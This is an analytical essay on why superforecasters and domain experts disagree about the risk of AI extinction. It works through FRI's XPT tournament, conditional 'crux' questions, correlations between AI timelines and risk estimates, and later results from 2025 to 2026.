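The figure is small partly because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to rise or fall. If she did, she should change it now. Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by her own 31.5%, average to her current forecast of 22.9%. If Blake had also said 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. If 15% is the right probability, the expected gap is 20.9 points, a reduction of only 1.8. Unless two people's positions might cross over, a crux can be expected to narrow the gap between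 them, in percentage points, only to the extent that they disagree about how likely it is to happen.

The sceptics also started from forecasts so low that they could not expect to raise them much. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. So even if a crux is worth only 5%, an unexpected result in the next few years could still change people's forecasts a good deal.

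The METR question also has problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked what "avoiding being deactivated" means. The phrase might cover an AI that rents space from several cloud providers and restarts any copy that goes down, or it might require breaking into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. One sceptic objected that an AI might only barely meet the criteria, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

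Here are the group medians for some of the more informative questions:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimate | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
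| Major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Each group would change its estimate most if people like its own members changed their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if the alignment researchers became much less worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs at all. FRI expects this question to widen the disagreement by about 10% for the median pair. The pattern could be plain loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that when someone whose judgement people trust has a change of mind, they infer that the person has learned something important.

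Neither group's median forecast would change based on the answers to several popular questions, such as whether US economic growth averages at least 4% up to 2030 or whether the US government requires testing of AI before release.

FRI concluded that no single question about the years to 2030 explains more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. It did not ask how people would react if several of the events it asked about happened together. That could matter more than any one event, because many of them would probably have a common cause.

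### Capable AI and AI that could overpower humanity

FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. Despite this near agreement, the two groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

The two groups gave very different dates for a later stage of AI development. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

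Of the two timelines, only the one for when AI takes over as the dominant force tracks the gap in risk forecasts. If that happens in 2045, there are 55 years in which AI could destroy humanity before the 2100 deadline, whereas a takeover in 2450 would come 350 years after it.

The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. They expected some important tasks to still need people even after AI had mastered 95% of domains, as they thought had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills, which it would need to gain control of material resources, to lag behind its reasoning. They put the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, at 20.4%, against 4% in the concerned group. One sceptic said that his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the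 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

The displacement forecasts don't establish that timing explains the gap, because the displacement date depends on whether people keep control of AI and whether they choose to hand power over, as well as on how fast AI improves. A sceptic who expects alignment to work might answer 2450 or "never", however quickly they expect the technology to advance. The displacement forecasts therefore already reflect much of the disagreement about danger, so it is no surprise that forecasts of displacement and danger are related.

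Ryan objected that the question also counts benign cases, such as people deferring to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or gradually turning themselves into something artificial. He suggested asking when AI will surpass humans by as much as humans surpass field mice, setting aside any limits that people deliberately impose. That would come closer to measuring capability alone. FRI agreed that its question was "highly imperfect" and said that one of the questions it most regretted leaving out was about superintelligence.

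A forecast about economic growth offers another check, since it doesn't mention power or control. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The two groups' ranges didn't overlap, with the highest sceptic at 11.2% and the lowest concerned participant at 15%. But the sceptics' median risk estimate was only 0.5% if such growth happened and 0.1% if it didn't. If they adopted the concerned group's 43%, their overall estimate would be 0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.1%, or 0.27%, still far below 20%. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2%, their estimate would fall from 22.4% to 19.9%, closing about a tenth of the gap. Calculations with medians are rough, but only a very large error would change this result.

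Participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people had managed to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as evidence that AI had become dangerously powerful.

### A thousand years of bad outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms from AI over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, whether through misuse or the AI's own behaviour.

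| Median chance that one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of a severe outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which is possible because medians need not be consistent with each other. The two groups' totals may therefore be even closer than in FRI's headline figures.

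The sceptics' probability works out at about 0.1 percentage points a year until 2200 and only about 0.02 a year after that. It is therefore uneven from year to year, although Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as spreading it more evenly over the thousand years. The sceptics expected the most dangerous period to come well before 2450, so they must have thought that AI could do great harm without becoming the dominant force in the world.

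Although the two groups agreed on the totals, they disagreed about what would go wrong. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction and a 3% chance that it would do so unintentionally, while the sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that makes life much worse. Readers can't tell from a single total for all these harms whether the sceptics expect the concerned group's catastrophe to happen later or expect a different one.

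FRI says it found "substantial evidence" that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods and for a wider range of harms. This describes the numbers fairly but is a less complete explanation of the gap in extinction risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also list how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond as drivers of the disagreement, alongside how long AI will take to far surpass humans.

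### Beliefs that go beyond AI

FRI's remaining hypothesis was that the groups approach the future in fundamentally different ways, and it concluded that such differences often did underlie their disagreements about AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

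Commenters questioned whether this last difference is general. One asked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on every subject or only on this one, in which case they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference follows from the positions themselves, because nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. A sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history needs a theory to explain why. FRI lists as an open question whether the same people would differ in the same way in other debates.

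Forecasters also disagreed about how much evidence the sceptics provided by not changing their minds. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, others should trust the argument less. A participant in the 2023 project replied that FRI had selected the sceptics because they were unconvinced. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics accepted this point but thought their unchanged views were still some evidence, since a closer look could have exposed flaws in their earlier reasoning.

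Both points are reasonable, but the selection of participants greatly weakens the evidence. The sceptics had already heard a version of the case for concern in 2022 and rejected it, so their second refusal is much less informative than the first. A writer on Astral Codex Ten reached the same practical conclusion. They had lowered their own estimate of the risk when superforecasters first turned out to be sceptical, and saw no reason to lower it again each time the result was repeated.

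## Whether long timelines and low risk go together in individuals

Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the domain experts did and thought extinction from AI less likely. These differences in medians don't mean that individuals who expect AI later also worry about it less, because two groups can differ on both questions even when the two beliefs are unrelated within each group.

If AI arrives sooner than superforecasters expected in 2022, it matters whether those with earlier timelines were already more worried about the risk. If they were, the others might become more worried as they shorten their own timelines. If not, a superforecaster could move her date forward by twenty years without changing her risk forecast.

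### Two gaps without a link

Here is an invented example with eight forecasters:

| Forecaster | Date of advanced AI | Risk of AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster A | 2050 | 0.2% |
| Superforecaster B | 2060 | 0.5% |
| Superforecaster C | 2070 | 0.5% |
| Superforecaster D | 2080 | 0.2% |
| Expert E | 2035 | 2% |
| Expert F | 2045 | 4% |
| Expert G | 2055 | 4% |
| Expert H | 2065 | 2% |

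A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is negative if people with later dates tend to give lower risks, and zero if dates and risks have no straight-line relationship. It is exactly zero among the four superforecasters, because the people with the earliest and latest dates gave the same risk, and it is also zero among the four experts. The fairly strong correlation of −0.49 across all eight people comes entirely from the difference between the groups' averages. On average, the experts' dates are 15 years earlier and their risks 2.65 points higher.

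Correlating people's ranks instead of their raw answers is a common way to limit the influence of extreme values, but it also gives −0.49 for the eight. The only remedy is to examine each group separately.

Similar timelines across groups also don't rule out a link between timelines and risk among individuals. In FRI's 2023 debate, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but within each group, those who expected it earlier could still have given higher estimates of risk.

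### The calculation that would settle it

Hadshar reports conditional risk only as group medians, and does the same for dates in a post on timelines. Neither account gives a correlation between a person's date for advanced AI and that person's probability of extinction. Grilo worked with individual forecasts, but only of extinction risk. FRI has put the tournament's raw data online, so a researcher could calculate the correlation without a new survey.

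Ranks would be the right choice for comparing individuals' timelines with their risk forecasts, because the risk forecasts are so spread out. In Grilo's analysis, the 95th percentile of annual AI extinction risk is 489,000 times the 5th. With the raw percentages, a few people who said 50% or 90% would largely determine the result. Taking logarithms would deal with that but exclude the people who answered exactly zero.

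A harder problem is that only 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine domain experts gave a date for advanced AI. To find the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* people, statisticians convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). If the nine experts showed a correlation of 0.5 between early dates and high risk, *z* would be 0.55 with a standard error of 0.41, and its 95% interval would run from −0.25 to 1.35. Converted back to a correlation, that interval is −0.25 to 0.87.

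The postmortem survey offers larger samples. FRI compared its respondents' answers with the same people's tournament forecasts, so it must be able to link the two. A researcher could therefore correlate each person's probability of AGI by 2070 with their earlier forecast of AI extinction. The correlations in this table are invented, and a positive one means that people who expect AI early give higher risks:

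| Timeline question | Group | People | If the correlation were | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Domain experts | 9 | 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.87 |
| Date of advanced AI | Superforecasters | 33 | 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.58 |
| AGI by 2070 | Domain experts | 21 | 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters | 78 | 0.3 | 0.08 to 0.49 |

Rank correlations have slightly wider intervals than these. Even so, the survey could probably detect a moderate link among superforecasters, but the question about advanced AI probably could not.

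About 26% of the superforecasters in the survey, or roughly 20 people, gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%. Another, simpler check would be to compare their extinction forecasts with those of the other 58. Any of the 20 who shared the superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction given AGI would have to put the overall risk at 0.5% or more, over twice the median of 0.225%. If the 20 were no more worried than the 58, then either they thought AGI was less dangerous than the others did or their answers were inconsistent.

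Some answers may be inconsistent, since some people gave explosive growth a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070. Such noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each of two answers were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

A researcher would also need to choose the questions in advance. FRI has at least five measures of timelines (advanced AI, Bostrom's affirmation, AGI, TAI and growth by 2100) and two of AI risk, which makes ten possible correlations in each group. If no link existed and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it would still be easy to find a spurious correlation by trying them all.

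### How strong a link to expect

The correlation between timelines and risk might be tiny even if timing affects risk as expected. If a later date only leaves fewer years for AI to do harm before 2100, someone who expects advanced AI in 2040 allows 60 years for harm and someone who expects it in 2080 allows 20. With the same danger in each year, their risk forecasts would differ by a factor of three, whereas participants' actual forecasts differ by factors of hundreds of thousands.

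If dates were spread evenly from 2040 to 2080 and the risks varied as much as Grilo found, the correlation between the logarithms of years remaining and of risk would be about 0.08. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take about 1,200 people, and the XPT had 169, so a result near zero would not show that timing has no effect. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 would be too strong for this mechanism alone to explain, and would suggest that people who expect AI early also differ from the others in some other way.

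There are two obvious candidates. Some people may simply think that AI is more powerful than others do, so they expect it sooner and also expect it to be more dangerous. Or some people may think that the world in general can change abruptly and break easily, and apply this to AI as they would to anything else. Comparing each person's date with their conditional risk, and with their forecast of extinction from nuclear war, would help to separate these explanations:

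| Why early dates and high risk might go together | Link with risk if AGI arrives | Link with nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| An early arrival leaves more years for harm | Very weak | None |
| Some people think AI is more powerful | Clear | Weak or none |
| Some people think the whole world is more fragile | Clear | Clear |

A person's nuclear forecast can stand in for their general outlook. Suppose that among superforecasters early dates correlate 0.3 with AI risk and 0.3 with nuclear risk, and that AI risk correlates 0.6 with nuclear risk. Among those with the same nuclear forecast, the correlation between early dates and AI risk is then (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.6²)), or about 0.16. General outlook would account for roughly half of the link in this invented case.

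### Worry about AI and worry about other dangers

Without that analysis, there is some indirect evidence, part of which suggests that people's AI risk forecasts reflect a general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute described participants' risk forecasts as "highly correlated" across subjects: people who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to do so for biological threats and nuclear war. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that this might come from differing beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is, or about whether regulators generally respond well to danger. The correlation would then have little to do with people's views on AI's abilities or misalignment.

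The disagreement over nuclear war supports the same conclusion. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The specialists' estimate is 7.4 times as high, close to the eightfold ratio for AI, and AI timelines can hardly explain the gap. FRI recruited only 12 nuclear specialists, so the ratio is uncertain, but it suggests that specialists in a danger would have been several times as worried as superforecasters even if everyone had agreed about when AI will arrive. One reason may be that people who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it.

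The correlation across risks has other possible explanations, though. If FRI calculated it for all participants together, it would have the same problem as the example of the eight forecasters, because experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for most risks. The correlation could also come from differences in how people report small probabilities. If one person treats 1% as the smallest probability worth entering and another enters figures as low as 0.0001%, their answers may differ on every question regardless of their beliefs about the risks. The risks also overlap, since some teams expected AI to cause harm through a pathogen or a nuclear war.

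General outlook can't be the full explanation either. If each person simply scaled a shared set of estimates up or down by a personal factor, the forecasts would be equally spread out for every risk. Grilo's figures show that they are not:

| Extinction risk | Median annual risk | 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 489,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0.00128% | 5,760 |
| Natural events other than disease | 0.000064% | 66,500 |

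The forecasts for AI are 85 times as spread out as those for nuclear war. Most of the extra spread is at the low end: the median for AI is ten times the median for nuclear war, but the 5th percentile for AI is about a seventh of the 5th percentile for nuclear war. Some participants evidently had a reason to dismiss the risk from AI in particular. They may have doubted that AI would arrive in time, or that it could kill everyone if it did, but the risk forecasts alone don't show which.

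### People who were good at predicting other forecasters

The reciprocal scores are another piece of indirect evidence. Hadshar reports that higher scores went with lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction within both groups. These are the medians for AI:

| | Top fifth of superforecasters | All superforecasters | Top fifth of domain experts | All domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
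| Extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| *Number answering* | *16* | *88* | *5* | *29–30* |

The top experts were much closer to the superforecasters than to the other domain experts. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the domain experts, though it is based on only five people.

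Hadshar adds that superforecasters, who scored higher than experts overall, were also more sceptical of fast progress. Higher scores went with lower risk estimates within each group, but the link between higher scores and expecting slower progress comes only from comparing the two groups. Hadshar gives no dates for advanced AI from the top fifth of scorers, so the best reciprocal scorers among the superforecasters could have expected it earlier than the rest.

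Top scorers in the table may have expected the danger to come later, which would fit longer timelines. Superforecasters as a whole placed 34% of their risk of catastrophe by 2100 before 2050, compared with 25% for the top fifth. Among domain experts, the share was 42% overall and 17% for the top fifth. The shares for extinction were also lower in the top fifth, at 2% rather than 8% for superforecasters and 33% rather than 37% for experts. This evidence is weak because the top groups had 16 and five people and the shares are ratios of medians.

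The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 that was only 15% below that of superforecasters as a whole, but their median for extinction was 77% below. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives about 5% for the top fifth and 18% for all superforecasters. So the top fifth differed from other superforecasters mainly in doubting that a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. This difference has little to do with timing, because expecting AI to arrive later should have lowered both forecasts by similar proportions.

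It is also unclear why the scores and the risk forecasts are related. One possible reason is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. Suppose the true group median is 0.4% and everyone guesses a figure halfway between that and their own belief. Someone who believes 0.01% guesses about 0.2% and misses by 0.2 points, while someone who believes 20% guesses about 10% and misses by almost 10 points. If the penalty depends on percentage points, worried people score badly and unworried people score well, even though both make the same mistake. Another possible reason is that people who know what the others think may move their own forecasts towards them out of respect for their judgement.

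All of this could be true even if the high scorers are no better at predicting the world. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy on the tournament questions that have since resolved and their views of long-run risk.

### Extreme about the distant future

Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

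Forecasters who overestimate how worried others are lose points on their reciprocal scores, so if the most worried forecasters make this mistake, they will also tend to have low scores. The overestimation and the low scores are therefore largely the same evidence, and together they are little more of a sign that worried forecasters have poor judgement than either is alone.

If the most worried forecasters were worried because they expected an imminent leap in AI, they should have given unusual forecasts for the next few years, such as very high benchmark scores or very expensive training runs. They didn't, so their concern probably didn't come from expecting imminent AI. They may still have expected advanced AI sooner than others did, for example in the 2040s rather than the 2060s, since a forecaster could believe that and agree with everyone else about 2024.

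The contrast is also some evidence against a general outlook as the explanation. Someone who thinks the whole world is fragile should expect more wars and epidemics in the next few years as well as by 2100. The pattern fits better with a specific belief about what very advanced AI will do, or with the confirmation-seeking that Karger and colleagues proposed.

Short-range questions leave less room for extreme answers than long-range ones. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and the latest result narrows the plausible range for next year's, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 can differ from the median by a factor of a million. FRI also paid for accuracy on short-range questions, which gave people with unusual views a reason to moderate them. A fair comparison would measure each person's distance from the median relative to the typical spread on that question.

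Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a link between timelines and near-term forecasts in another group of people. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence, a standard close to doing all human work, before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

This is consistent with the XPT result. Anyone who expects such AI within about five years has to expect fast progress almost immediately, but the XPT's domain experts gave a median date of 2046 for advanced AI, which didn't require remarkable progress by 2024. Epoch AI also argues that the link is not just common sense, because someone with long timelines can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if she thinks they are a poor measure of progress towards machines that can do everything. Epoch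 AI cites this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave AGI by 2100 a high probability but explosive economic growth a very low one, so they already treated AI's abilities and its effects as separate questions. Faster benchmark progress might therefore change when they expect advanced AI without changing what effects they expect from it. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include risk, so it can't show whether they would become more worried as their timelines shortened.

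### The Samotsvety forecasters

Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, predicted both early AGI and high risk from AI. In January 2023 its forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar. In a separate forecast, they gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts. This is closer to the XPT's question about advanced AI than to its question about Bostrom. A straight line between Samotsvety's figures for 2030 and 2050 crosses 50% in about 2042, which allows a rough comparison:

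| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI or AGI | 2060 | 2046 | about 2042 |
| Years from then to 2100 | 40 | 54 | 58 |
| AI risk by 2100 | 2.13% (catastrophe) | 12% (catastrophe) | 25% (takeover) |

Of the three groups, those with earlier dates gave higher risk estimates. But that is only three data points, and they have the same weakness as the two gaps in the XPT. The differences in risk are also out of proportion to the differences in dates. Samotsvety allowed about 1.5 times as many years for harm as the superforecasters did, but its risk estimate was almost 12 times as high. Its date was nearly the same as the domain experts', but its risk estimate was twice theirs.

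The risk questions are too different for these ratios to mean much. An AI takeover that killed few people would count for Samotsvety but not as an XPT catastrophe. If people used AI to kill a billion others, that could be an XPT catastrophe with no misaligned AI involved. Samotsvety's 25% is also conditional on no catastrophe happening before the arrival of highly capable AI systems that can plan and are aware of their strategic position, while the XPT's figures have no such condition. The AGI forecasts came almost three months after the XPT closed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between.

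When a reader asked about the discrepancy, a respondent gave reasons to favour each side. The XPT had more forecasters, paid them through reciprocal scoring, and its best scorers gave the lowest risk estimates. Samotsvety's forecasters had probably thought about AI for longer and may have known more about the technology, though the respondent called both of these guesses. Samotsvety does show that forecasters with a good short-run record can be concerned about AI. To learn whether early timelines were behind that concern, one would need the members' individual forecasts, to see whether those with the earliest dates were also the most worried.

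## What resolved questions and newer forecasts show, 2025 to 2026

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, and FRI published a study of how well people had done on them in September 2025. (It put the total number of questions at 172, presumably because it counted each date within a question separately.)

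### The AI results

Four of the AI outcomes went well beyond what most participants had expected. Three were scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. MATH consists of competition problems in mathematics, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

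| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

The domain experts were closer than the superforecasters on every question, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7, but on average they still gave these results only a one-in-four chance.

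All four outcomes in the table have a common cause, the rapid improvement of large language models after 2022, and anyone who foresaw it would have done well on all of them. Counted as one piece of evidence, the outcomes favour the experts by roughly 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times more likely on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters', which is the product of the four ratios.

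### Accuracy across all subjects

The experts' advantage disappears when FRI looks at all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical scores.

FRI expresses accuracy in standard deviations, which puts forecasts in different units on a common scale. If participants miss a price by $3 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, someone who misses it by $2 is one standard deviation better than average. If she is half a standard deviation worse than average on a question about carbon capture, her mean score over the two questions is +0.25.

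The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart on this scale, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

Climate technology helps explain how the experts could lose their lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts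 more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

A scoring rule can also give similar penalties to forecasts that differ as much as those on AI did. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave the Olympiad gold a chance of 2.3% gets a penalty of 0.95, and one who gave it 8.6% gets 0.84, so an almost fourfold difference in probability changes the penalty by about an eighth.

Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical domain expert beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.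 Taking a median helps when people err in different directions, but most participants erred in the same direction on AI progress, so the median could not correct their error.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their risk forecasts for 2100 to see whether accurate short-term forecasters held a particular view about extinction. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and took the median risk forecast in each. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concluded that short-term accuracy gives limited evidence "about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible so far".

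A correlation near zero does not rule out a weak link. Even with all 169 participants, a measured zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, especially since many of them were easy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. A more direct test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with forecasts of extinction caused by AI. But with so few AI outcomes, all driven by the same trend, that test would mostly separate people who had expected language models to improve quickly from people who hadn't.

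Still, the result weakens the argument that the experts should be believed on extinction because they were closer on AI progress. A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 might have averaged their medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, to get 1.7%. If accuracy on benchmarks carried over fully to extinction, evidence of 2.5 to 1 for the experts would raise their weight from 50% to 72% and the reader's estimate to about 2.3%. Counting the four outcomes as independent would raise the estimate to almost 3%. With no carryover, it would stay at 1.7%. The near-zero correlations suggest that the carryover is small. This might be because benchmark scores bear on how soon advanced AI will arrive, while most of the 2022 gap between the groups was about what it would do after that.

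The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their record of accuracy on short-run questions. On the XPT's own short-run questions, however, they were no more accurate than the experts, and on AI questions they were less accurate. The most accurate people in the tournament also did not give lower estimates of risk than the least accurate, so a good record is not a reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

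The AI results give a specific reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 timelines, which were too long if benchmarks are a good measure of general progress. But figures from the follow-up survey imply that adopting the experts' timelines would have raised the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk only from 0.225% to 0.29%.

### Objections to relying on the extinction figures

Predicting little change works on most short-run questions, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but it could be badly wrong about rare disasters for a long time before anyone noticed. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster gets the better score in every year without a disaster. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, so the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of twenty has about an 82%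 chance of a better record after a decade. Three years of XPT results can't rule out this kind of error.

Nobody can wait to find out whether a forecast of human extinction was right, so Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of life or money. People can observe these losses and might learn something from them about larger ones.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises FRI on its expert panel, and his co-author go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they reposted in autumn 2026. They think forecasting is valuable in general, but that estimates of existential risk from AI have no validated model or method behind them and so present intuitions as measurements. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would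 ignore the number and ask for evidence. They also argue that a government imposing burdens on people owes them an explanation, which a bare probability does not provide. They mainly criticize high estimates, but their objections apply equally to taking reassurance from the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Their objection is strongest against estimates given without reasons. XPT participants wrote long rationales that readers can inspect and dispute, but the tournament has no way to show that the step from those reasons to a particular number is reliable.

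Language models are now another example of good short-run forecasting combined with very different estimates of risk. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) test of forecasting ability. Two months later FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost the same as the 12% that the XPT's domain experts gave in 2022. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

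These models learned from human writing about AI risk, so their agreement with worried experts is hardly independent support. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to find out how far the models' success on traditional questions will carry over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. It is also unclear how far superforecasters' success will carry over.

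### Timelines in FRI's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves since the summer of 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2022, experts expected AGI earlier than superforecasters did, but this order had reversed by the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

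Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought 80% likely. The XPT's dates for advanced AI, 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters, did not depend on that assumption. Without it, the LEAP experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their conditional 75% chance by 2065 likewise becomes 60%, and a straight line between these two points reaches 50% at about 2057. If the superforecasters' forecasts were spread out in the same way, they would reach 50% at about 2054.

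The LEAP definition of AGI is also much more demanding than the XPT's four tests. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A forecaster who expected a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in 2046 could reasonably expect AGI under the LEAP definition a decade later.

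LEAP also surveyed a different mix of experts from the XPT. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers rather than AI specialists like the XPT's domain experts. LEAP's sample is far larger than the group of nine specialists who gave a date for advanced AI in 2022. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

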